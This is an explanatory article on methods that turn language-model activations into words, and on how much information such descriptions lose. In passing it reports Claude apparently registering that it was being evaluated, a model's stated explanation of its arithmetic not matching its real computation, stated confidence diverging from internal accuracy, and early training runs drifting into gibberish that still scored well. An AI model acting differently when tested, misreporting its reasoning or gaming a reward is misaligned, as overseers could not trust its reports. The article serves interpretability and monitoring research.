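# What is lost when a language model's activations are described in words

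## Activations and the methods that turn them into words

Activation verbalization is the practice of turning a language model's internal state into text that a person can read. A language model such as Claude or Gemini takes in words and produces words, but in between it works with long lists of numbers, called activations, that mean nothing to a human reader. Since 2020, researchers have built several tools that convert an activation into a ranked list of words, a set of labels, the answer to a question or, since 2026, a few paragraphs of English.

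Safety auditors now quote the text these tools generate. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the newest of these tools, reports that the generated text indicated Claude was aware that it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Such figures depend on the accuracy of the text. A text of a few hundred words may omit much of what the activation encodes, and it may also include things the activation never encoded.

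### From text to activation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second step that processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one token position after one layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, an activation has 3,584 numbers, according to MaxChess's model card *Qwen2.5-7B NLA Affect AV*.

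The contents of the residual stream change a great deal across the layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the residual stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores are its prediction of the next token.

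*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, follows the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through the 34 layers of Google's Gemma-3-4b. A correct continuation takes two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to eight legs, and neither "spider" nor "eight" occurs in the prompt. At each layer, the article converts the activation at the last token into candidate words. The lower layers gave "been", "not" and "a", which can all follow "has" but are unrelated to animals. "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

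In many experiments a concept behaves approximately like a direction, which is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across all the numbers in the vector. No single number stands for "spider". Researchers can add a direction to an activation or remove it. On the spider prompt, researchers at Anthropic swapped the direction for spider with the one for ant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. So the direction helped determine the answer, at least in that case.

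A vector of 3,584 numbers has room for only 3,584 directions at right angles to each other, and a model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by using overlapping directions, so each number takes part in many concepts at once. This is one reason nobody can read an activation one number at a time.

To test an activation for a known property, such as whether the text is in French, researchers use a probe, a small classifier (usually linear) that they train on labeled activations. Probes can be very accurate. One that the researcher Chalnev trained on activations from Qwen3-8B identified the language of a text 99.5% of the time from the activation at its last token. An accurate probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Researchers also have to think of the property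 first, whereas a method that returns words might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

### Ranked tokens and labelled features

The oldest of these methods needs no training. The unembedding matrix normally comes into play only after the last layer. In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to activations from the middle of GPT-2 instead:

scores = W · norm(h)

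Here h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the unembedding. In the largest GPT-2, this calculation turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. This method, called the logit lens, also produced the candidate words in the spider example. On GPT-2, the early guesses were often wrong but plausible. Partway through the word "autoregressive", after "aut", the top guess at a middle layer was "oreceptor", which changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only part of what is going on, and expected activations to hold other information that no ranking of tokens would reveal.

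The logit lens hardly works on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no plausible predictions on the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Layers change the format of the residual stream as well as its contents, so the final decoder can be the wrong one for an early activation. The paper's tuned lens corrects for this by adding a small trained translator for each layer. The later Jacobian lens does so by averaging an activation's effects on the model's output over many texts.

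Lenses of this kind can express an activation only in single tokens. A sparse autoencoder has a larger, less tidy vocabulary, which it learns from activations alone. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into an internal code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the code needs some restriction, or the network could simply copy its input. In a sparse autoencoder, the code has a huge number of slots, and training penalises the network for using more than a few at a time. Once trained, the network turns an activation into a short list of active slots, or features, each with its own strength and direction.

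The features come without names, and there can be millions of them, so language models usually write the labels, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The labelling model looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and notes what they have in common. The labels vary in quality. On Neuronpedia, a public site for this kind of research, one feature from layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B has the label "release, noun, explicit, implicit", from which a reader can learn little about the feature.

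### Activation oracles

Because language models are good at putting things into words, several groups have tried feeding activations directly into one. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) and SelfIE (Chen et al., 2024) insert an activation into the prompt of a model with no special training and let the model continue the text. LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) instead fine-tunes the model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers the researchers already know.

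Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened that training to make a general tool. The input to an activation oracle is a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one activation v from the target model (the model under study) to the vector h at each placeholder:

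h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction scales v to length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ then gives it the same length as the vector already in place. The output is an ordinary written answer.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a target model's hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions from seven existing classification datasets. For the rest, the oracle had to produce the tokens just before or just after the text that the activations came from. This task needs no human labels, so it can use any amount of text.

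One test used models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that works from a model's internals. The word appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have found it by recovering the input text. This is decent evidence that these tools can extract information that exists only inside the model.

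The answers are much less reliable than their fluency suggests. Karvonen and colleagues observed that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. An oracle might also draw conclusions that the target model never drew. In Anthropic's example, a target model may have registered several facts about a user without combining them to conclude that the user is Irish, and the oracle might draw that conclusion itself. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) rewrote the training questions and supplied activations from five neighbouring layers at once, among other changes. Their benchmark score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but they still found frequent hallucinations.

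### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but nobody has the answers for most of what an activation encodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to rebuild the activation from a code, but the code is English text.

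It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five text snippets about a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's vector. It outputs the description, which the paper calls an "explanation". The reconstructor receives no information about the original activation except the description. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It multiplies the vector computed at the end of its own prompt by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant vector to produce the rebuilt activation.

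A training step goes like this:

1. The target model processes a batch of text, and the researchers collect activations from one layer, about two thirds of the way up in the main Claude versions. They rescale each activation h to length 1.
2. The verbalizer samples a description of each activation. In the versions for open models it samples a whole group of alternatives.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into a rebuilt activation ĥ.
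4. The squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² measures how far off the rebuilt version is. The reconstructor's weights move one step in the direction that reduces it, which is ordinary regression.
5. The same error with a minus sign, −‖h − ĥ‖², is the verbalizer's reward. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a higher reward more likely next time.

The verbalizer must be trained with reinforcement learning because its weights affect the error only through the words it samples. Each training step updates both models in parallel, and each update holds the other model fixed.

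This loop doesn't reward the text for being true, or even for being in English. Gibberish would score well if the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising. Unmodified copies of the target model also made a poor starting point, because the verbalizer had never processed a mid-layer activation in place of a word and produced nonsense.

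Fraser-Taliente and colleagues addressed both problems with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the text up to that point in 150 to 200 words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to what it had learned in the warm start.

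The prompt for Claude's summaries asked for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and what such a model must be "thinking about" at that point. The researchers write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases into the descriptions. They did not study these biases carefully. The layout of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with bold headings, survived all later training. Some of Claude's ideas about what is worth mentioning probably survived too.

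After the warm start alone, the fraction of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. Their descriptions must stay under 500 tokens, and the training texts were longer than that, so the verbalizer can't get a good score by reproducing the whole input, though descriptions do sometimes quote sentences from it.

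In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and took the activation at the line break after it, before the model had written any of the second line. The description of that activation calls the text humorous verse and repeatedly gives "rabbit" as the likely ending, the word the model went on to use. It also quotes a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

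Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026), and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens. Chalnev's version works on Qwen3-8B and allows 128 tokens per description. Its warm start used the kind of data that oracles train on, a mixture of question answering and predicting the surrounding tokens, with no summaries by another model. Chalnev judged the descriptions plausible but "very lossy", and found them to be mostly guesses at the text around the activation. The warm start may be part of the reason. Chalnev expected a verbalizer that begins by guessing the original text to keep doing so, because the reward reinforces whatever already helps the reconstructor.

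*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes public versions of the method on Neuronpedia for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. These tend to produce three paragraphs, two on the wider context and a last one on the token itself. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* (kitft) documents a smaller version for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, whose training text came half from chat logs and half from web pages.

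### A passage and its summary

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues print one of the warm-start pairs. The text is an account of a 1519 political purge in Joseon Korea, and it breaks off mid-word at "is described in detail in the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary makes five points about the text.

| In the text | In Claude's summary |
|---|---|
| The arrests looked like a coup, except that the king had approved them | "court intrigue and factional conflict" |
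| The date of the arrests, 15 November 1519 (from an earlier part of the text) | Present |
| War Minister Yi Jang-gon, who had arrested the officials of the Sarim faction, pleaded for consultation with the ministers, which saved the prisoners from immediate execution | Absent |
| The cabinet met the following day to discuss the fate of an official named Jo | Present, with a guess that quoted speech will follow |
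| The last word is incomplete | Two of the five points: "Joseon" has to come next, before anything else |
| The tone is that of a formal chronicle | One full point |

Claude wrote this summary from the text without seeing an activation, so it is a training target for an NLA rather than an example of NLA output. It shows the kind of selection the verbalizer learned to imitate. Two of its five points are about the unfinished word, which makes sense for a summary about predicting the next token, but it leaves out the war minister who prevented the executions.

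Anyone can spot that omission by comparing the summary with the text. Comparing an NLA description of the activation at "Jos" with the text shows much less, because the activation is not the text. If the description leaves out Yi Jang-gon, we can't tell from it whether the activation held no trace of him or the verbalizer didn't put that trace into words. If the description mentions 1519, we can't tell whether the date came from the activation or from the verbalizer's existing information about Korean history.

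Nobody has a full inventory of an activation to check a description against. Identifying what a description leaves out therefore requires independent evidence of what the activation at a token like "Jos" encodes.

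## What a single activation encodes

That evidence comes from experiments that read or alter activations without a verbalizer. Nobody has run all of these experiments on the activation at "Jos" or on any other single activation. Researchers have studied one kind of content at a time, often in different models, so any account of a whole activation has to combine results from separate studies.

In these studies, "encodes" can mean that content is recoverable, used or reportable. Content is recoverable if a probe can predict it from the activation. The model uses content if changing it inside the activation changes the output as expected. Researchers test this by removing a direction, swapping it for another or adding more of it (steering). Content is reportable if the model could state it correctly when asked. Several experiments show that recoverable content is not always used or reportable.

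An activation's content can also be categorical, graded or geometric. A category either applies or doesn't, such as whether a text is in French. A graded quantity, such as confidence, can take any value on a scale. In a geometric encoding, many possible values each have their own position, like points along a curve, and the distances between them matter. A sentence can name a category with little loss, but it loses more when it describes a quantity, and more still when it describes geometry.

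### Topics and entities

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "Texas". To find out whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a stand-in that replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. In the stand-in, a group of Texas features linked Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

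So the state is a category here, and the model uses it. A description containing the word "Texas" would lose little except the strength of the signal, which sometimes matters. When the researchers swapped in places that are not US states, they had to make the signal stronger to change the answer.

An activation can encode several categories at once. In the same study, researchers gave the model prompts in English, French and Chinese that asked for the opposite of "small". Of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model produced a synonym in the right language, although this took six times the natural strength. When they replaced the language features, the model answered the same question in a different language.

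These are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their results show that a model can work this way, but not how often it does.

### Grammar

Evidence for syntax goes back to 2019, when John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe. Linguists draw the grammar of a sentence as a tree in which each word hangs from the word it depends on. In "The dog that chased the cat barked", "cat" and "barked" are neighbours on the page but three steps apart in the tree (cat, chased, dog, barked). "Dog" and "barked" are one step apart. Hewitt and Manning looked for a single matrix B that turns the activations hᵢ and hⱼ at two words into this distance:

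‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between words i and j

They found matrices that did this well for two language models, ELMo and BERT. A similar probe recovered each word's depth in the tree from a single activation, as the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖². These results showed that the trees could be recovered, but not whether the models used them.

This geometric encoding is a problem for methods that describe one activation at a time. Depth is a property of a single activation, so a sentence can convey it ("this is the main verb"). But the tree in these experiments consists of distances between activations at different words. Even a perfect description of the activation at "barked" would give only one of the two points needed to calculate each distance.

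More recently, Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, examined bracket depth and indentation in text such as code, along with position in a table and the size of numbers, in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. When the model could work out the value from the token's identity, the activations lay on a clean curve. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, they had a higher-dimensional layout or no coherent one. Ordinary grammar nearly always involves several positions, so the way activations encode it is probably among the harder things to describe in a short phrase.

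### Counting characters

Bassi and Tomar followed up a study of line breaks. Many emails, scanned articles and code files have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line will end, a model needs a count of the characters already in it, which is not obvious from a list of tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the third line, the model assigned high probability to breaks in the right places.

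Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages lie on a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. The model therefore doesn't store the count as a distance along one direction, even though a linear probe on activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65.

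The model uses this curve. When the researchers deleted the dimensions the curve occupies, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the activation for a 42-character line with the average activation for other character counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

Arranging 150 values along a curve lets all the vectors have a similar length while neighbours stay distinct. If the values were evenly spaced on a straight line, either the vectors at the high end would be very long or the gaps would be so small that noise would blur 41 and 42 together.

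The curve also helps the model compare quantities. To tell whether a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count with the width of the earlier lines, which it represents on a similar curve. Some of its attention heads, the units that move information between positions, rotate one curve so that it best matches the other when only a few characters remain. If each quantity were a single number, the equivalent operation would multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

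Describing this as "about 42 characters into the line" keeps the count but drops the layout that the comparison relies on: which counts are close together, how fast the similarity falls off, and how it turns negative for more distant counts and then positive again. The description may even be too precise. Probes that guessed the exact count had a typical error of about 5 characters, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign of noise in the encoding.

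### A rhyme before the line

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLA on the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, which comes from the study by Lindsey and colleagues. In that study, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" had switched them on. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to write the second line word by word and find a rhyme when it reached the end.

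The researchers then intervened at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write towards "habit". Injecting features for "green", which they had found in another poem, could make the line end in "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. For this couplet, the interventions had an effect only at the line break, and they changed the middle of the line as well as the end. In the original line ("His hunger was like a starving rabbit"), the "rabbit" features promote the word "like", which sets up the comparison. Without them, the model used a different transition.

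In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their features may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

These results came from one proprietary model and a complicated method. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used simpler tools in *What's the plan?* to test 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They generated 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. To find a direction from one rhyme to another, they subtracted, for example, the average activation for lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain". They then added a multiple of that direction at a single token of a new poem. Most of the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed without the intervention.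 Only the models weakest at rhyming did much worse.

When steered towards "-ight", for instance, Gemma2 9B replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that the words before the rhyme lead up to it, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. In steered lines, it chose a word with the steered rhyme about as often as it restored the original rhyme in unsteered lines.

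Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Someone who described only the line-break activation in one of the other models might find no plan and wrongly conclude that the model had none.

Suppose a description of Haiku's activation at the line break reads "probably a rhyme with rabbit". This keeps the leading candidate and the fact that a rhyme is coming. It omits "habit", so a reader can't predict what the model will write if "rabbit" becomes unavailable. A longer description, such as "rabbit, or possibly habit", could name both words but would still leave out their weights. Descriptions can still carry enough of a plan to be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later changed the rhyme in about half of their attempts by editing a description.

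### The user and the situation

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) is an early and influential study of what a chatbot represents about its user. It describes linear probes on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B that classify users by age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The data came from synthetic conversations, including 4,000 for the four age groups.

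But children write differently from pensioners, and a classifier could pick up much of this from the words without any help from the chatbot. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some simple part of the input predicts the target. The ceiling is how well the full input can predict it, and no activation can beat that, because the model computes the activation from the input. The useful figure is the probe's share of the space in between:

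share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's tests, on small transformers that estimate a statistical quantity, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. This drop doesn't show a worse encoding, because the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. Garg also revisited four influential probing studies of language models, one of them on user demographics, and computed a floor from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others. Without such a floor, a high score for a probe of age or education doesn't show that the model inferred anything about its users beyond what is on the surface of the text.

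Interventions give better evidence. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a method that extracts a compact representation of what a model has inferred about its user, alters it and puts it back. Changing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. The request's wording can't explain the difference, so the model must be using something like an estimate of the user's intent.

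Models also estimate what situation they are in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists awareness of being evaluated as one kind of content, alongside psychological states such as desperation and low-level facts such as a word's part of speech. Games are convenient for studying these estimates because researchers know the true situation. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the researchers trained probes for facts about other players, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card, then steered the model along the probes' directions. In repeated games, steering toward a particular opponent strategy brought the model's choices closer to what it would do against that kind of opponent in around 70% of trials. The researchers conclude that the model's beliefs influence its actions, but only weakly.

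### Confidence

Confidence is a clear example of a graded quantity that a single activation can encode. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had open models answer each question 50 times and recorded how often the answers were correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from a single activation, taken under a prompt that did not mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.80.

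A second probe predicted the confidence the model states when asked. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed below 0.04 in every layer. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response, a related measure of similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the activation pattern for high stated confidence pointed partly away from the pattern for being right.

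Miao and Ungar's claim that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong and fails to say so goes a little further than the evidence. Some questions look hard, and by Garg's argument a probe could learn this from the wording that the activation carries. The lack of overlap is still a problem for descriptions. If a verbalizer writes "the model is confident", the reader can't tell whether this refers to the chance of being right or to the confidence the model is about to express.

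In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models act on confidence. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. From the questions it answered correctly, they chose 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then added this difference or its opposite, scaled to a few percent of an activation's length, to the model's activations on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of them when pushed furthest toward low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed furthest toward high confidence.

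That effect is very large, but it is slightly less surprising than it sounds because the abstention option's score had helped to determine the direction. Kumaran and colleagues also decoded activations from just before the answer and concluded that the probability the model gives its answer and the confidence it states in words are both "lossy readouts" of something richer.

As with rhymes, a model may encode its confidence at one token and not at another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces stated confidence to a token next to the answer, where the model stores it and later retrieves it when stating how confident it is.

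*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probability that a forecasting model writes at the end of its answer. When the model wrote 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when it wrote 0.75, it was right only 44% of the time. On average, the written figure was off by 0.093 and the probe by 0.044. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, since the researchers trained it on which answers were correct. The two were almost equally good at ranking answers from doubtful to safe, so the written figure lost little information about the ranking but was less accurate about how likely each answer was to be right. A verbal description such as "fairly confident" loses more than a written number, because it doesn't distinguish 0.65 from 0.85.

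### Beliefs with a shape

A model may also have to keep track of several possibilities at once, each with its own probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with an artificial source of text. The source is always in one of three hidden states. At each step it emits a letter (A, B or C) and may move to another state. An observer who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state, but can hold a belief η, a list of three probabilities that sum to 1. After each new letter x, the best possible update is:

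η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one state to another. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Each belief about the source's state is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. For this source, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the letters, without telling it about states or beliefs, and then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final-layer activations to the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief went with which activation and refitted the map, the points collapsed into the centre, so the fitting alone had not produced the fractal.

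The activations encode more than next-symbol probabilities. A second source shows this because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the transformer's activations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. This match required joining the activations from all layers into one long vector. The final layer alone did not contain the full geometry, so a description of one layer's activation would have missed part of the belief, however good the verbalizer was. Even for the three-state source, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that activations partway through the computation form a markedly different fractal and match the correct beliefs only later.

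Similar shapes exist in an ordinary language model. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right average and spread. Activations for different averages lay along one curve, and activations for different spreads lay along another.

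The researchers then tried to change the model's estimate of the average from 300 to 500 by moving its activation halfway along the straight line towards the activations for 700. The predictions centred on 500 but became far more spread out than they should have been, because the straight line cut across the bend and left the region where activations correspond to a sensible bell curve. Moving the activation along the bend instead kept the spread much closer to its proper value.

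For this activation, "the numbers average around 500" gives the average but leaves out the spread. "Around 500, give or take 100" gives both, which is enough only because an average and a spread define a bell curve. A belief over three hidden states also fits into a sentence if the writer gives every probability, such as 62%, 31% and 7%. "Probably the first state" leaves out the exact probabilities, which the model needs to update correctly on the next letter. Real text raises far more possibilities, and *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) points out that the correct probabilities for natural language can't feasibly be computed and compared with a model's. The clear results therefore come from toy problems, and it is unknown how far they apply to text like the Joseon chronicle.

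### Recoverable, used and reportable

Even when a model uses some content, the direction that detects it best is usually not the one that changes it best. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in three models:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. The matrix Σ describes how much activations vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects heavily for that variation, which makes a good probe. As λ grows, the direction approaches plain Δμ. For a fair comparison, each direction was scaled to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Across ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best direction for steering was closer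 to Δμ than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations.

Suppose, for example, that activations for reviews vary with length as well as sentiment, and that the two signals overlap. A sentiment probe can improve its score by subtracting the length signal, so its direction comes to include "minus length". Adding that direction to an activation then changes the length signal too, which does nothing to change the sentiment.

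This matters for the experiments on games, which steered with probe directions. The weak effect of beliefs on actions may be partly due to a poor choice of direction. A failed intervention also doesn't prove that the targeted content has no effect on the model's output.

A model's reports can also omit content that it uses. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and it presumably appears many times in the model's training data. A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the same model has been trained on the same data. If it described the activation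 as "adding the ones and carrying the 1", the description would sound plausible but be wrong.

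## How much information a vector and a sentence can hold

At a single token, an activation may encode a topic, a place in the grammar, a character count, two possible rhymes and a degree of confidence. A description has to convey all of this in a few sentences. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, lets us compare the two by measuring information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight takes three.

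### Counting bits

An activation in Qwen2.5-7B consists of 3,584 numbers, usually stored at 16 bits each, so it takes up 57,344 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂ 152,000 ≈ 17.2 bits. A 150-token description therefore holds at most about 2,580 bits, and a 20-token sentence at most about 344. Measured in bits, the vector is about 22 times as large as the description and 167 times as large as the sentence.

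Both sides of the comparison are much too high. The figure for text would be right only if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely at every position, which would produce gibberish. Entropy takes the actual probabilities into account:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has 0.08 bits, because anyone can nearly always guess the result.

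English is quite predictable too. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) measured how much Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about passages from old books fell when a specially trained input let it reproduce them perfectly. On average, it fell by 4,391 bits for 1,438 tokens, or about 3 bits per token. At that rate, a 150-token description holds roughly 450 bits and a 20-token sentence about 60.

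Some of those bits have nothing to do with the activation. A verbalizer samples its words at random, so two descriptions of the same activation will differ. The quantity that matters is the mutual information between a description Z and an activation h, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(h; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The last term is the entropy left in the description once the activation is fixed. It comes from sampling, so it has to be subtracted.

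Plain language is also an inefficient code. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), a study of how much text an AI agent's memory needs, calculates that its examples require between 110 and 281 bits of information, which 7 to 17 tokens could hold in principle. The two plain-language formats in its tests needed about 20 tokens for each component of the state. A more compact code needed about 10.5 per component, but the language model reading it decoded it less reliably.

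The vector holds less information than its 57,344 bits could encode, because most of the numerical precision is unnecessary. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) searched 100,000 texts for pairs that gave a model exactly the same activation at the last token and found none, even after rounding each number to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deepest layers. Half the bits can therefore be removed while every one of these texts keeps a distinct activation, but this is an easy test, since 17 bits in total are enough to give 100,000 texts different labels.

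Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, estimated the entropy of real activations. They trained an autoencoder whose code consists of zeros and ones, which makes the entropy of the code easy to calculate. The method gave the correct entropy for artificial vectors whose entropy was known. They ran 262,144 texts through Llama-3.2-1B and took activations at tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to 1,024. At each layer, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. Deeper layers had more entropy and levelled off later.

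Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth and loses or distorts whatever exceeds it. Some of the levelling off may instead be due to the autoencoder's limits. In another of their tests, which used prompts asking for a sentence's sentiment, adding more worked examples lowered the entropy, so a longer prompt doesn't always mean more information in the activation.

### From prompt to activation to description

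If the model's weights are fixed, the prompt determines the activation, so the activation can't have more entropy than the prompt. At 3 bits per token, a 20-token prompt has about 60 bits of entropy. An English prompt would need about 19,000 tokens to reach 57,344 bits.

The data-processing inequality extends this to the description. When each step of a chain depends only on the one before it, no step can add information about the start. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, applies it to a fact Y that the text T before the activation settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks:

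I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T) = H(Y)

A description can hold no more information about such facts than the activation does, and the activation can hold no more than the text. A monitor that reads activations or descriptions therefore can't judge these facts better than the best possible monitor that reads the transcript.

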